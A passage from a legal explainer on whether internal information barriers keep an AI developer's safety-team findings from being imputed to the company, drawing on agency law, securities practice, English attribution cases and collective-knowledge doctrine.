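# Whether internal information barriers stop one team's confidential knowledge being imputed to the rest of an AI developer

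## What an information barrier is and what it means for a company to know something

An information barrier is a policy, backed by access controls, that stops information in one unit of an organisation from reaching another. A unit may be a team, a department or a whole subsidiary. Barriers are also called "Chinese walls", "firewalls" or "screens". Banks, law firms and accountancy firms have used them for decades because they serve clients whose interests conflict. AI developers write such policies too. A developer may want to keep a partner's trade secrets from its own engineers, or a safety team's findings from the people who sell the product. Keeping the information in place depends partly on engineering and discipline. Whether the policy changes what the law treats the company as knowing is a separate question, which depends on what it means for a company to know something.

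The securities industry has the longest written record of using information barriers. A bank's merger advisers may learn of a takeover weeks before the market does, while traders at the same bank deal in the target's shares. In 1988 the US Congress enacted the Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act, which requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves) to keep written procedures against the misuse of "material nonpublic information" (facts that investors would care about and the public does not have). Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described the industry's practice in a March 1990 report. According to SIFMA's *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (2020), the common features were training, review and restriction of trading, physical separation, and formal procedures for taking a person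 "over the wall", which means sharing the confidential information with someone on the other side of the barrier.

*SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*, part of the UK Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, allows a firm that "establishes and maintains" a Chinese wall to withhold information held in one part of its business from the people it deals with in another. Maintaining the wall includes taking reasonable steps to keep it effective and to monitor it, so a policy that nobody enforces does not qualify.

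### The parts of a barrier

A barrier starts with a written rule about who may not tell what to whom. The Law Society of New South Wales' *Information Barrier Guidelines*, for law firms that want to act against a former client, illustrate what else it needs. Under them, the firm appoints an experienced lawyer as compliance officer for each barrier. That officer keeps a record of every "screened person", anyone who holds the former client's secrets. Screened people promise in writing not to pass the secrets on, and the lawyers on the new matter promise not to ask for them. Only screened people and the compliance officer can open the old files, whether paper or electronic. Everyone at the firm receives training, which covers the penalties for a breach.

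*Good Walls, Better Compliance* (Pinedo, 2012) summarises regulators' examinations of nineteen broker-dealers. Many of them ran their information barriers from a central "control room" inside the compliance department. Bankers report a deal to the control room, whose staff judge whether the information is material and whether the deal belongs on a monitoring list. The firm then reviews trading for signs of misuse. Most of the nineteen also kept a log of their contacts with outside investors. Trading records give a bank some chance of catching a leak afterwards, but few other organisations have such a convenient record to check.

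Some people need to see information on both sides of a barrier. A compliance officer cannot police a barrier without knowing what is behind it, and a chief executive is responsible for every unit in the company. Such people are said in the trade to be "above the wall". In Pinedo's account, SEC staff worried about senior executives with that status who received confidential deal information without monitoring or restriction, even though they managed units that traded. Above-the-wall staff also matter when deciding what the company knows, because a barrier between two teams does little to keep a fact from the company if its chief executive has read the report containing it.

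*Young v Robson Rhodes* (1999), an English judgment available free on BAILII, sets out the terms of a real information barrier. Three accountants at Robson Rhodes had been helping members of a Lloyd's insurance syndicate sue the syndicate's auditors when their firm decided to merge with those auditors. The judge let the merger go ahead with a barrier in place. The three accountants swore that they had told nobody what they knew, and undertook not to discuss the case, let others discuss it in front of them, or vote at any meeting that concerned it. The firm sent the papers to its outside solicitors and deleted the electronic files, except for one copy on floppy disks that the solicitors kept. The syndicate members could send in an independent computer auditor to check. Until the litigation ended, the three could not work in the same premises as anyone on the other side or have professional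 contact with them. The judge did not restrict social contact because he thought the prospect of a leak at social events was fanciful.

### What it is to know something

A company has no mind of its own, so the law starts with what the people who act for it know.

Actual knowledge is what a particular person is aware of. The US Supreme Court applied this ordinary meaning in *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued over how Intel's committee had invested his retirement money, and a pension statute gave him three years to sue from the day he had "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach. Intel had emailed him notices, and its records showed that he had visited the website with the disclosures many times. He testified that he did not remember reviewing them and had not known his money was in hedge funds or private equity.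 The justices held unanimously that a person who receives a document does not necessarily know what is in it. They were interpreting only that statute, but the words have the same ordinary meaning elsewhere. An unread test report in a shared folder gives nobody actual knowledge of its contents, though a court may infer from the circumstances that somebody read it.

Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing because a reasonably diligent person would have found it out. Sulyma had the means to find out, and might well have lost under a statute that counted constructive knowledge. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, distinguishes having "reason to know" something from being someone who "should know" it. An estate agent who notices small piles of sawdust around a building and decides not to look further has "reason to know" of termites,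 because she already has facts that point to them. If she never inspects the building, she has no such facts, so at most she "should know" of the termites, and only if she owed somebody an inspection.

Wilful blindness, which means suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it, is closer to actual knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces, the defendant must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate action to avoid learning of it. Neither carelessness nor running a known risk meets that test. In that case Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a rival's deep fryer in a market where it carried no US patent markings and copied all but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell the product, without telling him that the design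 was a copy. The lawyer failed to find the rival's patent and wrote a favourable opinion. The justices found this silence, in effect a small information barrier around the company's own lawyer, even more telling than the copying, and upheld the verdict against Pentalpha.

English judges have sometimes used a longer scale. DeMott quotes five grades of knowledge from *Baden v Société Générale*, from highest to lowest: (1) actual knowledge; (2) wilfully shutting one's eyes to the obvious; (3) wilfully and recklessly failing to make the inquiries that an honest and reasonable person would make; (4) knowledge of circumstances that would reveal the fact to such a person; and (5) knowledge of circumstances that would prompt such a person to ask.

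Imputation treats one person as knowing what another knows. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. A company's employees are its agents in this sense, which is unrelated to the software called AI agents. DeMott gives the example of Bernard, who sells a painting for its owner, Isabella, and tells the buyer it is a Vermeer. Bernard knows it is a forgery, but Isabella does not. If the law imputes Bernard's knowledge to her, the buyer can sue her for fraud. The rule has exceptions, notably where the agent owes a duty of confidence to someone else. American courts also say they "impute" constructive knowledge, which blurs the distinction between the two concepts. Constructive knowledge concerns what a person failed to find out, whereas imputation in the agency sense usually starts from something that someone did find out.

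### Whether the information moved, and whether the company knows it anyway

If no messages or gossip cross a barrier and the access logs are clean, that is good evidence that the people on the far side lack actual knowledge, but no evidence that the company lacks knowledge. The law imputes an employee's knowledge to the company even if the information never reaches another team. As DeMott explains, the law charges the principal with the fact whether or not the agent passed it on. The injured party does not have to prove that the two of them agreed to keep quiet.

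A leak still has consequences for the employee who receives the information. Courts do not generally impute a company's knowledge to its individual employees, so a product manager who has heard nothing is personally in a better position than one who has seen the report, though the company's position may be the same in both cases.

People confuse the two questions partly because the best-known barrier cases are about the movement of information. In *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), the House of Lords considered whether the accountancy firm KPMG could investigate the affairs of a government agency in Brunei after working for the prince who had chaired it. Some 168 KPMG staff had worked for the prince, and the firm had learned where his assets were and how he held them. KPMG put up a barrier for the new project. It chose staff who said they held none of his secrets, gave those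 working in London a restricted room in a separate building, ran separate file servers and deleted the old electronic files. Its solicitors interviewed everyone on the new team, and 146 people from the earlier work confirmed that they had not discussed it with outsiders. The solicitors could not trace another 23. The judges stopped KPMG from continuing because it had not shown that there was no real risk of disclosure.

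Lord Millett, who gave the reasons for that decision, started from the premise that "unless special measures are taken, information moves within a firm". The judge in the Robson Rhodes case, whose judgment is on BAILII, quoted him a few months later and thought the crucial question was "will the barriers work?" That is the crucial question for a former client who fears that his secrets will reach an opponent. For law firms, even imputation can be a presumption that information moves. The Law Society of New South Wales describes an assumption that knowledge travels freely within a practice, which a firm may sometimes rebut by proving it had an effective barrier.

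That reasoning does not apply to a buyer with a forged painting. The buyer's claim against Isabella never rested on an assumption that Bernard had told her, so proof that he had not told her does not defeat it. In some regulated fields, a rule does make a firm's knowledge depend on whether information passed between its people. Under certain FCA rules, for example, a firm does not act "with knowledge" if a Chinese wall kept the knowledge from the individuals involved. Without such a rule, evidence that the information was not passed on may be irrelevant to the injured party's claim.

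### Guarding an outsider's secret and isolating bad news

Information barriers with the same written policy, folders and permissions can serve different purposes. KPMG's barrier was meant to protect information that the prince, an outsider, had entrusted to the firm. The firm owed him a duty of confidentiality, and he stood to lose if the information got across the barrier. A barrier around a company's own bad news protects nobody outside the company. The company is free to tell its own staff, but it has chosen an arrangement that keeps the news from its decision-makers.

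One way to tell the two apart is by who is harmed when the barrier works. The prince went to court because he feared the barrier would fail. A customer who buys a defective product is harmed when the barrier holds, because telling the sales staff what the testers knew might have protected him.

DeMott treats the wish not to hear bad news as a normal hazard of acting through other people. An agent may keep quiet because he fears that the truth would stop a deal and cost him his fee, or because the principal has made it clear, in words or otherwise, that she would rather not know. Imputing the agent's knowledge to the principal removes much of the reward for such an understanding. A written barrier around bad news records such an understanding in writing. The barrier may still have a respectable purpose, such as sparing colleagues a stream of unconfirmed alarms. Motive matters a good deal to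 a charge of wilful blindness but much less to imputation, which does not require proof that anyone meant to hide anything.

### An invented case

An imaginary example makes the differences easier to follow. An AI developer has a safety team, which includes a red team that deliberately attacks or misuses models to find their dangers. On 3 March the safety team finds that a new model gives dangerous drug doses in answer to ordinary medical questions. A written firewall policy keeps the result from the product team. On 10 March the product team, unaware of the result, releases the model and describes it as safe.

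On the day of the release, the members of the safety team have actual knowledge of the danger and those of the product team have none. Whether the product team has constructive knowledge depends on what a reasonably diligent team would have asked before release. Wilful blindness would require somebody who believed there was very probably a problem and took steps to avoid having it confirmed. None of this yet settles what the company knew when it called the model safe.

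Four variants change one fact at a time.

- Variant A: the company's own rule is the only thing that kept the result back. No outsider had any claim to secrecy, and the company could have lifted the rule on any day between 3 and 10 March.
- Variant B: the safety team did not discover the danger itself. Another company did, and disclosed it to the team under a confidentiality agreement that forbids the team to pass it on, even to colleagues.
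- Variant C: nobody has the whole result. One team knows that the model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms in arithmetic exercises. Another knows that many users ask about medicines, and a third has retired an old filter that used to answer dosing questions with a standard warning. Each fact looks harmless to the team that holds it.
- Variant D: the safety team works for a sister company. The same parent owns both businesses, but the people who found the danger are not employees of the company that released the model.

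## The general rule that an employee's knowledge counts as the company's

In variant A, only a rule the developer wrote for itself kept the safety team's result from the product team. Agency law, which covers acting through other people, determines whether the developer counts as having known about the dangerous doses when it called the model safe on 10 March. American and English judges start from different rules, and the American rule is simpler.

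### The rule in the United States

State judges have made most American agency law, case by case. Lawyers usually look it up in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary by a private body of judges, academics and practitioners. Courts often follow the Restatement, although it does not bind them. DeMott was its reporter, the scholar responsible for drafting it. Under section 5.03, which she quotes in draft, the law imputes to a principal any fact that an agent "knows or has reason to know" if the fact is material to the agent's duties. So if an estate agent sees the sawdust and does not investigate, the law treats her client as also having reason to know of the termites. Imputation affects only the principal's legal relations with outsiders, such as customers or lenders.

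The condition about the agent's duties excludes a good deal. In *Huston v. Procter & Gamble Paper Products Corp* (2009), a federal appeal summarised by FindLaw, Priscilla Huston said that she had complained to two supervisors about sexual harassment at work and that they had ignored her. The judges held that the supervisors' knowledge did not count as the company's. Under their test, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins reported it, an employee's knowledge of harassment counts if he is senior enough for it to matter to his general duties as a manager, or if the company employs him specifically to deal with harassment. According to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR, the judges wrote that Procter & Gamble employed the supervisors to "keep the machines working". The case arose under a discrimination statute, but the judges drew their test from agency principles. A red-teamer is in the opposite position,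 because the developer pays her to find dangers in the model.

California judges have put less weight on seniority. In *Phoenix Technologies Ltd. v. VMware, Inc* (2017), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California instructed the jury that Phoenix, the company bringing the claim, knew whatever an employee learned in the course of the job and ought to have passed on, "whether Phoenix's employee communicated the knowledge to Phoenix or not". He relied partly on an earlier California appeal, *FMC v. Plaisted*, which treated the knowledge of rank-and-file staff the same way as that of officers and managers. On that view, a developer would be treated as knowing what a junior tester discovered, even if no manager read her report.

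VMware also argued that Phoenix should be treated as knowing what two of its employees had learned about VMware's products before Phoenix hired them. The judge disagreed because the employees had done that research for their own reasons. DeMott finds that most American courts are less concerned with where an agent learned a fact. She points out that a principal often picks an agent for his experience, so it would be odd to treat the agent as setting that experience aside once hired. This disagreement does not help the developer in variant A, because its staff found the problem by testing its own model during working hours.

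American courts do not charge a principal with a fact that its agent once knew but had forgotten by the time he acted. Some courts presume that the agent still remembers a fact he learned recently. DeMott prefers this approach because agents may find it convenient to forget bad news. The presumption could apply to the safety team, which had found the dosing problem only a week before the release.

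### Up to the company, but not down or across

Imputation runs in one direction, from agent to principal. DeMott illustrates this by reversing her forgery example, so that Isabella, the owner, knows the painting is a fake, while Bernard, who sells it for her, believes it is a Vermeer. Courts do not impute Isabella's knowledge to Bernard, so the buyer cannot sue him for fraud. She compares the principal to a basketball team, which scores whenever a player does, although a given player does not score every time the team does.

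In the reversed example, Isabella is liable if she kept the truth from Bernard knowing that he would misdescribe the painting, because she used an innocent person to mislead the buyer. Her own knowledge and plan are enough to make her liable, without imputing anyone's knowledge to anyone else. For a developer, the equivalent would be an executive above the wall who has read the safety team's report and lets an uninformed product team announce that the model is safe.

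Two employees of one company are not each other's principals, so one's knowledge is not imputed to the other. People who say knowledge is "imputed to the other team" usually mean that it is imputed to the company. A team is not a legal person and cannot sign a contract or be sued, so its knowing something normally has no legal consequence.

The phrase has a precise meaning in two situations. The first is when the unit is a separate company, as in variant D, because a subsidiary is a legal person whose knowledge a court can ask about. The second is when a legal outcome depends on what the individual who acted knew, such as the trader who placed an order. In that situation the claimant must show knowledge on a particular side of the barrier, and showing that the company knew may not be enough.

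Section 2332 of California's civil code is an apparent exception. As set out in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it treats a principal (here, the company) and its agent (the employee) as each knowing anything that the other knows and should have passed on. But the section begins with the words "as against a principal", so it is most naturally read as helping people who sue the company, without adding risk for its employees. DeMott notes that some older authorities used downward imputation, which treats the agent as knowing what the principal knows, in this way to make the principal liable. She also describes a few modern decisions under a debt-collection statute that go further and treat a debt collector as knowing what the creditor knows about whether the debtor has a lawyer, because otherwise a creditor could defeat the statute by saying nothing.

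### The argument that the barrier kept the company ignorant

A lawyer for the developer in variant A could argue that, because the safety team obeyed the policy forbidding it to share its result, the people who decided to release the model did not know about the doses, and therefore the company did not know either.

The first step can be checked by reading the policy. The second depends on evidence, and may well be true if the barrier held. The third depends on the unstated assumption that a company knows only what its decision-makers know, which American courts have long rejected.

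Bank of America tried much the same argument in *Sanders v. Magill* (1937), a California Supreme Court case. A. H. Magill and his wife had borrowed $15,000 on a promissory note secured on land. After the land was sold, they still owed about $6,450, and in 1933 the bank agreed to take $2,500 and hand over the note. Nobody in the negotiations mentioned the thirty water company shares that the bank also held as security for the debt. When the bank later tried to sell the shares for itself, the woman who held the note on Magill's behalf sued. The bank asked to undo the bargain because of a mistake. It admitted that some of its officers had known about the shares, but said that those who negotiated with Magill had thought the shares were already sold.

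The bank's lawyers conceded that they had found no authority for this argument. The judges rejected it as an invitation to fraud, since it would allow a corporation to deceive people "by not letting its right hand know what is in its left hand". The case is a limited precedent for barriers because the bank had no written policy of silence, and the judges also based their decision on evidence that the officer who opened the negotiations had the shares in his own possession throughout. Still, the judge in the Phoenix case relied on the passage eighty years later. It is also hard to see why a company that deliberately kept itself ignorant should fare better than one that was merely disorganised.

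DeMott writes that if a fact is material to the principal's dealings with an outsider, the principal cannot defeat imputation by showing that the agent withheld it on the principal's instructions. This rebuts the last step of the developer's argument and also explains why she is dissatisfied with the traditional justifications for imputation.

Joseph Story, the nineteenth-century judge and treatise writer, justified imputation by arguing that an agent has a duty to tell his principal what matters, so the law presumes that he has told her. But courts impute the agent's knowledge even when the principal can prove that he kept silent, so this presumption cannot be the whole reason. If it were, a firewall policy would be an excellent defence, because it removes the duty to tell and proves that nobody told. Oliver Wendell Holmes said instead that the law treats agent and principal as one person.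 DeMott finds this appealing but incomplete, because it fits awkwardly with the exceptions to imputation and with the fact that an agent's knowledge is imputed to the principal but not the reverse.

DeMott's own explanation is based on control. The principal chooses the agent, instructs him and decides what he is paid for, and these choices affect how willingly he reports bad news. Without imputation, Isabella could pay Bernard by the sale, never ask about forgeries, keep the money if nobody complained and disown him if somebody did. DeMott calls this dealing on the basis of "heads I win, tails you lose". She thinks the reasoning applies at least as strongly to organisations, because those in charge would otherwise be tempted to leave bad facts with staff who have no part in the company's dealings with the person harmed. She compares the result to the Circumlocution Office in Dickens's *Little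 Dorrit*, a government department into which people with grievances disappeared. A safety team that never meets customers and is barred from speaking to the staff who do is uncomfortably close to that description, even if its founders had good motives.

In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley finds the Restatement's explanations limited and sometimes unpersuasive, but she holds that people should not escape the consequences of their choices by acting through agents. On that principle, a company that benefits from dividing its work among teams should also bear the legal disadvantages of doing so.

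### What the developer could still argue

The wording of California's section 2332 leaves room to argue that an information barrier prevents imputation. It covers what an agent "ought, in good faith and the exercise of ordinary care and diligence, to communicate", and a tester whose employer has forbidden her to report across the barrier could be said to have no such obligation. The Ohio Court of Appeals (1927) reasoned similarly about a vice-president at a company with many departments. It described him as the agent of the bond department "and nothing more", and cited a rule that an agent's knowledge binds the principal only if he had authority over the matter or a duty to report it.

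Neither point helps the developer much. Courts apply the standards of good faith and ordinary care, which would mean little if an employer could rewrite them in a staff handbook. A policy against telling the product team may still allow the safety team to tell the chief executive, and if so, it ought to have done that. The reasoning about Kelly depended on how narrow his job was, whereas dangerous answers from the model are clearly part of a safety team's job.

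Where a company is the principal, it seems enough for imputation that the customer dealt with the company, even if not with the employee who had the knowledge. *Lucas v. Pollock* (1992), a California appeal court decision quoted by the legal-research site Alexi, states the rule more narrowly. It repeats an older statement that imputation applies only in favour of a third person dealing with the agent, who is entitled to rely on what the agent knows. Read literally, that would make the knowledge of an AI developer's testers irrelevant to its customers, who deal with its website and sales staff and have never heard of the testers. But the California Supreme Court counted the knowledge of whichever bank officers knew about the shares, even though Magill had dealt with the bank's negotiators and not with those officers.

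Legislators sometimes allow an organisation's offices to be treated separately when deciding what it knows. Public.Law's *Probate Code section 4308* reproduces a California provision about powers of attorney, which authorise one person to manage another's affairs. A bank or other business that works through employees has actual knowledge of a fact about a power of attorney only if the information has reached its home office or a place where an employee is responsible for acting on it, and that employee has had a reasonable time to act. What an employee at one branch knows does not count as known to an employee at another. The provision would hardly be needed if dividing a business into branches were enough to keep their knowledge separate.

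### The cost to blameless companies

The rule can be harsh. A second developer might have no firewall, train its testers well and require them to report dangers within the hour. If one tester finds the dosing problem and, out of laziness, tells nobody, the rule still treats this developer as knowing as much as the one that ordered its testers to keep quiet. DeMott accepts that this may seem unfair to a principal that took every reasonable precaution, or more. She defends the rule partly on the practical ground that a test based on fault would require a trial about the quality of each company's internal reporting, with most of the evidence in the company's hands. She also argues that the strict rule gives companies a reason to choose and supervise their people carefully and to build reporting systems that work.

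The rule might instead discourage a company from looking for problems if it can choose how hard to look. If everything a red team finds immediately counts as the company's knowledge, a cynical developer could decide to have a smaller red team. That would protect the developer less than it appears to, because "reason to know" and wilful blindness cover some of what it avoids finding, and in some fields the law imposes a duty to test. But reason to know and wilful blindness are harder to prove than knowledge recorded in a written test result, so the concern is fair.

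Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, proposes a different test for corporate criminal law, based on how a company manages information and how obvious the fact was, judged by how comparable companies would perform with the same information. The test is still only a proposal, but under it a sensible barrier might count in a developer's favour, and one that kept safety results from the people making release decisions would probably count against it. The test would also suit the second developer, which had one lazy tester.

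The rule is somewhat less harsh than it first appears, because knowing of a danger does not by itself make a company liable. The claimant must still show a false statement, a breach of duty or whatever else the claim requires. Fraud cases raise a further dispute, related to the idea of collective knowledge, about whether a court may combine one employee's knowledge with another's innocent statement.

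### The exception for an agent who has turned against the principal

Agency law also has two exceptions to imputation, and a defendant with a firewall might hope to fit into either of them.

The first, which the Restatement covers in section 5.04, concerns an agent who acts against the principal's interests. DeMott illustrates it with a purchase of land. Bernard is buying a site for Isabella's museum when he learns that someone else has an unrecorded claim on it. The law does not charge Isabella with his knowledge if he keeps quiet because the seller has bribed him, but it does if he keeps quiet because he would lose his commission when the deal collapsed. This is because Isabella set up the commission, and his silence was a predictable result of it, whereas she had no part in the bribe.

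The adverse interest exception applies only when an agent's conduct is so hostile to the principal that he has in effect stopped acting for it. Mixed motives are not enough. Even then, the agent's knowledge still counts as the principal's if an outsider dealt with the agent in the reasonable belief that he was authorised, or if the principal keeps the benefit after learning the facts. According to *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013), the exception causes most trouble when senior managers commit a fraud and new managers take over and sue the auditors for missing it. The auditors reply that the company knew about the fraud through its old managers. Auditors have historically won these cases, but Loewenstein thinks the Restatement may have made that result less certain.

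If a tester buried the dosing result because a rival had paid her, her employer might come within the adverse-interest exception, although customers who relied on the company's word could still overcome it. A team that keeps quiet because the company told it to is doing what the company wants, which is the opposite of acting adversely to it.

### The exception for an outsider's confidence

The other exception is more promising for some barriers. The law does not impute an agent's knowledge to the principal if the agent owes someone else a duty to keep it from the principal. When a lawyer learns one client's secret, for example, the law does not treat her other clients as knowing it. DeMott also cites *Reinninger v. Prestige Fabricators*, a North Carolina appeal about a company physician who had an ethical duty not to pass on what employees told him as patients. The court declined to treat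 the employer as knowing what they had told him.

The physician's case shows that the exception can apply to someone inside the company. But his employer had no right to the information and could not have obtained it by changing a policy or giving him an order, because the confidence belonged to the patients. A developer can get the dosing result the same day in either of those ways.

An employee who obeys a firewall policy owes her duty of silence to the company. Under section 8.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent must not use or communicate the principal's confidential information for her own purposes or a third party's. Under section 8.09, she must follow the principal's lawful instructions. Both duties exist for the principal's benefit, and the principal can release her from them. To fit variant A within the exception, a court would have to treat the company as an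 outsider entitled to keep its information confidential from the company itself.

Under section 8.06 of the same Restatement, an agent who needs a principal's consent to a conflict of interest may leave out facts that the principal has made clear it does not wish to know. The provision determines whether the agent has wronged the principal, but it gives the principal no defence against a customer, who never agreed to the arrangement.

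Variant B is different because another company supplied the information under a promise of confidence, so that company has a right to have the team keep it confidential. Such agreements are common at AI developers and raise separate problems.

### English law

English judges have traditionally cared more than American ones about how an agent came to know something. In *Société Générale de Paris v Tramways Union* (1884), which DeMott recounts, a company's secretary learned while attending a relative's funeral that another party had a claim over some of the company's shares. The court held that the company did not know of the claim, because he was not representing it at the funeral. Most American courts would have asked only whether the claim mattered to his job. DeMott doubts that a modern English court would apply the case so broadly where a company had made a false statement to induce a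 deal. The case also differs from that of a safety team, which learns things while working for the company.

English law has no single test for what a company knows. Under the approach associated with *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995), a judge asks what the rule being applied is for, and whose knowledge must count for it to serve that purpose.

That approach can address DeMott's worry about companies leaving damaging facts with uninvolved staff, but it has to be applied to each rule separately. For example, a rule meant to make companies act on what they discover would fail if a company could avoid it by keeping the discovery from its board.

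The Upper Tribunal's *Rangecourt SA v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) shows how far this approach can reach. In 2017 some staff at Banque Havilland, since renamed Rangecourt, wrote a presentation about using manipulative trading to break the link between Qatar's currency and the US dollar. Its first title was "Setting fire to the neighbour's house fund", according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal finds that Banque Havilland devised a plan*. The regulator accused the bank of breaching Principle 1 of its rulebook, which requires a firm to conduct its business with integrity. According to the trade publication AML Intelligence, the bank replied that the conduct of its staff, including the head of its London branch, could not be attributed to it.

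The bank lost, for reasons set out in A&O Shearman's *Important Authority On Corporate Attribution* (2026). Given the purpose of Principle 1, the tribunal decided that an employee's lack of integrity could be attributed to the firm simply because his conduct was part of its business. It reasoned that a firm that benefits from its employees' activities should also be responsible for the harm they wrongfully cause. The tribunal refused to count only the people who direct the firm, because the duty covers all of its business, including the parts its leaders don't know about. It allowed a possible exception for very junior staff, whose misconduct it might not be "fair and just" to hold against the firm. It also cut the fine from £10 million to £4 million, partly because the bank had investigated thoroughly and co-operated.

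Slaughter and May's *Global Investigations Bulletin* (2026) calls this the first detailed judicial analysis of attribution in regulatory enforcement, and the law firm HSF Kramer describes the use of vicarious liability and agency law as a novel route to a breach of Principle 1. The case is only indirectly relevant to AI developers, because most of them are not subject to the FCA's principles and it concerned dishonourable conduct by particular people. A safety team that tests a model and follows the instructions it is given has done nothing dishonourable. But A&O Shearman expects the reasoning to influence cases under other rules. Since February 2026, companies have had less reason to expect that an English court will look only at their senior decision-makers.

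### Variant A

Under the general American rule, the developer in variant A most likely knew about the dangerous doses from 3 March, the day its safety team found them. The result was material to the team's duties, the team was not acting against the company's interests, and it owed no outsider a duty to keep the result confidential. The firewall policy explains why the product team was still unaware a week later, but it does not stop the team's knowledge from counting as the company's. A customer who relied on the description of the model as safe could therefore treat the developer as having known otherwise, although he would still have to prove the rest of his claim. Nobody could treat the product manager as having known, because the result never reached her.

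An English court would first ask which rule the customer was relying on. If the rule was meant to protect people from dangers that a business has discovered, counting only the product team's knowledge would reward the developer for its barrier, and the reasoning in *Meridian* weighs strongly against that. If the rule required the person who made the statement to have been dishonest, the developer would have a much better case.

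A small change in the facts could matter more than the policy does. If an automated test had recorded the dangerous answers in a file on 3 March and nobody had opened it by the 10th, there would be no actual knowledge to impute, because software is not an agent in the legal sense. The customer would have to argue that somebody had reason to know or failed in a duty to look. If instead a pharmacist had written to the developer's published address for safety reports, the developer would have had notice as soon as the message reached the person in charge of that inbox, whichever side of the firewall that person sat on. DeMott explains that a formal notification takes effect when it reaches an agent with authority to receive it, even if the agent passes it to nobody.

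## Adding up what different teams know, and what a company should have known

In variant A, the safety team knew that the model gave dangerous doses, and a court could impute that knowledge to the developer without considering what any other team knew. In variant C, nobody at the developer knew this. One team knew that the model sometimes confused milligrams with micrograms, another that many users asked about medicines, and a third that the old dosing filter was gone. Ordinary imputation would attribute only these three facts to the developer, and each looks harmless by itself. To hold that the developer knew of the danger, a court would have to combine the facts itself, relying on the disputed idea of collective knowledge, or decide that the developer should have combined them.

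### Bank of New England

The usual authority for collective knowledge is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a bank's criminal conviction. US banks had to report any cash transaction over $10,000 within fifteen days. On thirty-one occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer, handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and the teller cashed them together for a total of more than $10,000. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, after receiving a grand jury subpoena. A jury convicted it of thirty-one wilful failures to report, but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers.

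The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find that the bank knew it had to report. Under ordinary imputation, if any one employee had learned on the job that multiple cheques required a report, the bank knew it too. The judge also told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

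The bank objected that this would convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeal judges disagreed, because large companies divide knowledge as they divide work, and they did not think a company should escape conviction because no single employee had enough of the information to understand its significance. They called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a bank with the compartmentalised structure common to large corporations. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to a company that deliberately compartmentalises knowledge with a firewall.

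The evidence makes the case a weaker precedent than this language suggests. The head tellers were among those responsible for filing reports at the branch, and they knew about both McDonough's withdrawals and the filing rule. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that one of them, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". A bank auditor had discussed the rule with both head tellers. Jurors who believed this evidence did not need to combine different employees' knowledge to find that the bank knew. They acquitted both women of helping the bank to break the law, but that is a different question from whether the women knew the rule.

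The trial judge also allowed the jury to infer knowledge if the bank had consciously avoided learning about the reporting requirement, and to find wilfulness in "flagrant organizational indifference". She told jurors to consider how the bank taught its staff the law, checked that they obeyed it and responded to warning signs. Employees had speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected him of arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports. The appeal judges thought that failing even to inquire, in those circumstances, could amount to flagrant indifference. So the conviction may rest as much on suspicions that the bank's staff ignored as on any adding up of facts that each employee knew innocently.

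Diamantis describes the case as a purer example of scattered knowledge, in which separate tellers cashed the cheques and another employee knew the reporting rule. But according to the judgment, a single teller handled all the cheques on each visit. His version is closer to variant C than the real case is.

Later courts have been cautious about adding up employees' knowledge. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) notes that some have endorsed the doctrine, but that acceptance is far from universal, particularly in civil cases. Diamantis reported in 2019 that only one court had unambiguously endorsed it since its introduction into corporate criminal law. He also cites a 1997 article by Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, who argued that academics had misread the Bank of New England case as adopting the doctrine.

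### Science Applications

The case most often contrasted with it is the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for releasing recycled radioactive materials, and repeatedly certified that it had no conflicts of interest. It was also working for two companies involved in cleaning up nuclear buildings at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a project expected to produce recycled materials for sale. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment.

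The trial judge told the jurors to treat everything SAIC's employees knew as "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, they could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. They found against SAIC, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million. The jury awarded only $78 for breach of contract, so almost all the money depended on the finding that SAIC had acted knowingly.

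The appeal judges set aside the verdict under the Act and ordered a new trial. Congress had defined "knowingly" to cover actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and did not mean to punish honest mistakes or mere negligence. Under the pool instruction, the jury could have held SAIC liable even if nobody there knew about both the Commission's contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The judges thought this would in effect punish negligence with triple damages. They did not clear SAIC, because a new jury could rely on evidence that some employees knew about both sets of contracts.

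The judges distinguished the Bank of New England case on two grounds. The first was that proof of wrongful intent there had depended on specific employees. This is hard to reconcile with the trial judge's instruction, which allowed the jury to rely instead on the bank's own flagrant indifference. The second, more convincing ground was that the First Circuit had wanted to stop companies from escaping liability by splitting up what they knew, and Congress had already addressed that problem in the False Claims Act by covering deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. A Senate report had described the target as "ostrich-like" conduct by officers who insulate themselves from what their subordinates are doing.

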